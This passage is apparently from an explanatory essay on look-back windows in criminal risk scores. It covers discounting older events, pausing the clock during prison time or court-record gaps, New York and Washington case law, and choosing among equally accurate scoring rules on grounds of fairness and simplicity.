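Discounting older events loses almost no evidence for a young person with a five-year record, but for someone with a forty-year record it loses more than three-quarters of the evidence and doubles the error. Discounting can still be worthwhile if the person has changed, because equal weights would then give a precise estimate of their past behavior rather than their current behavior.

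A nine-year window also keeps nine observations, and their average age is four years, the same as under the 0.8 discount, so the two rules are similar apart from the window's abrupt cutoff. The length of the look-back often matters more than its shape. A two-year window, for example, keeps only two observations, which gives a standard error of 28 points.

### When the clock starts and whether it stops

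Suppose someone commits a crime in January 2018, a court convicts them in January 2020, and they leave prison in January 2023. In January 2028, the record is ten years old counting from the crime, eight from the conviction and five from release. For prediction, it is natural to count from the crime, because the conviction date also depends on how busy the court was. The release date also matters, because the person's time at risk starts again then.

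The law often treats time in custody differently from time in the community. In New York, an old felony can increase the sentence for a new one only if the old sentence was imposed within ten years before the new crime. The statute, quoted in *People v Holman*, excludes time in custody for any reason from the ten years. In *People v Hernandez* (2025), New York's highest court held that this exclusion also covers time in jail before sentencing for the old crime. A felony sentence from 13 years before a new crime can still count if the person spent four of those years in custody.

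Washington State restarts the clock instead, because the five crime-free years in its gap rule must be *consecutive* (Fearing, *State of Washington v. Lilton Lamar Green*). Suppose someone has completed four of those years when they go to jail for a month for breaking the rules of their supervision. After release they would need another five years, rather than the one year left if the clock had only paused. *WA Washout Overview* (2022) lists this kind of confinement, and any misdemeanour conviction, as interrupting the crime-free period. The state's supreme court held in *State of Washington v. Matthew T. Schwartz* (2019), in an opinion by Owens, that jail for unpaid court debts doesn't restart the clock.

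If a risk score restarts the clock after a month in jail, it ignores the person's previous four years of good behaviour. That makes sense only if whatever led to the jail term predicts a new offence. Pausing the clock during that month is easier to justify, because time in jail provides little evidence of how the person would have behaved in the community.

For example, suppose someone's only arrests were 5.5 and 4.5 years ago, and they were in prison from four years ago until one year ago. They spent three of the last five years in prison. The expected rates in the table use the earlier constant-rate formula, (1 + n)/(2 + T).

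| Five-year look-back | Arrests counted | Years at risk | Expected arrests a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar time, treating prison as clean time | 1 | 5 | 0.29 |
| Calendar time, leaving prison out of time at risk | 1 | 2 | 0.50 |
| Clock pauses in prison | 2 | 5 | 0.43 |

The first row is a mistake, because the person couldn't have been arrested on the street during those three years. Either of the other rows could be right. If people change as they get older, even in prison, events should probably age in calendar time. If an event should count for less only as the person lives in the community without another event, the clock should pause while they are in prison. A court can test both versions in step 3 to see which predicts better.

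### Months with missing records

A record can look clean because the person was in prison, or because the courts issued few warrants for missed dates. New York City's courts suspended most in-person hearings on 17 March 2020. The main criminal courts issued few warrants for missed dates until September, according to the Mayor's Office of Criminal Justice's *Local Law 25 of 2018 Report* (2021). The recorded failure-to-appear rate fell from 23.9% in the first three months of 2020 to 16.1% in the rest of the year. According to the office's *Local Law 25 of 2018 Report* (2022), the courts issued almost no warrants for summonses, which cover minor offences, until 26 July 2021, and incomplete data on virtual hearings made it difficult to calculate an accurate rate for that year.

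A two-year window for summons warrants ending on 1 September 2021 covered only about eight months of normal recording. Someone with a constant rate of 0.5 warrants a year would have a 37% chance of having no recorded warrants over two normal years, but a 73% chance over this window. The best remedy, as with time in prison, is to leave the missing months out of the time at risk and pause the clock during them.

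Such a gap can affect the data used for testing even after it has dropped out of the look-back window for new arrests. The Criminal Justice Agency retested its score on cases from 2022 and 2023, so every five-year look-back in the retest included these months. A ten-year window will include some of them until July 2031.

Some changes in recording are permanent. Since New York's bail reform, a court usually has to wait 48 hours after a missed date before issuing a warrant, which gives the defence lawyer time to bring the client in. Someone who missed a date and came back the next day might have a warrant on their record if this happened in 2018, but not if it happened in 2025. Recent warrants therefore tend to involve longer absences and may be more predictive, even if people's behaviour hasn't changed. A shuffle test would detect this difference, but the court couldn't tell from the result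 whether people or recording rules had changed. Comparing only events recorded under the same rules would help.

A look-back rule also has to specify how to treat a warrant that is still open. The *Local Law 25 of 2018 Report* (Mayor's Office of Criminal Justice, 2026) found that 47% of outstanding Criminal Court warrants in the city date from 1995 or earlier. Scoring the missed hearing separately from the open warrant keeps an old missed hearing from counting as recent because the warrant is still open.

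### Choosing among rules that predict equally well

Two rules can look equally accurate because the test was too small to tell them apart. In the Dutch birth competition, the best model for the survey had an F1 score of 0.76 on 395 people, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.68 to 0.83. In the register test, which had a million people, the interval was 0.589 to 0.593. A court should decide in advance how much accuracy it is willing to lose, then require evidence that the real loss is smaller.

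If several rules pass, they may still disagree about individuals. Singh and Castillo found 78 point scores for the Catalan prisons that were almost equally accurate on the training data. The scores often gave the same item very different points, but two chosen at random agreed on 91% of people in the test, and all 78 agreed on nearly 70%. Most disagreements were about people close to the cut-off between low and high risk.

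Look-back windows of three, five and ten years may predict equally well. The choice between them would still matter for people near a cut-off who have events between three and ten years old, though not for people with no events or only events from the last three years. Before choosing a window, a court should count the people whom the choice would affect, in total and by group.

When accuracy doesn't settle which look-back window to use, a court can choose on fairness and clarity. DeMichele and colleagues found that shorter histories could match longer ones, which suggests that courts may often be in this position. Any comparison of error rates and calibration across groups should hold constant the share of people flagged. In *Toward a Fairness-Aware Scoring System for Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2022) present a way to build point scores that lets policymakers specify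 how much accuracy they would give up for fairness. Deciding this before seeing the results stops a court from picking whichever definition of fairness favours its preferred window.

A simple rule may lose little accuracy. Wang and colleagues found that several simple models predicted reoffending as well as more complicated ones. A defendant can also understand and check a rule like "We ignore missed dates after three years." If a decay weight predicts no better, the simpler rule is preferable, unless the problems caused by its abrupt cutoff outweigh the benefits of simplicity.

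Singh and Castillo suggest giving each person the lowest score that any of the equally good models produces. They argue that when the evidence is ambiguous, the doubt should favour the person whose liberty is at stake. In their test, this lowered the false positive rate from 43% for a typical single score to 28%, but it missed 31% of the people who returned to prison, up from 17%. Raising the cut-off on a single score would have changed both rates in a similar way.

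For look-back windows, their proposal would mean giving each person the lowest score among several windows. This is the same as using the shortest window for everyone, since a shorter window can't raise anyone's score if the points and cut-offs stay the same.
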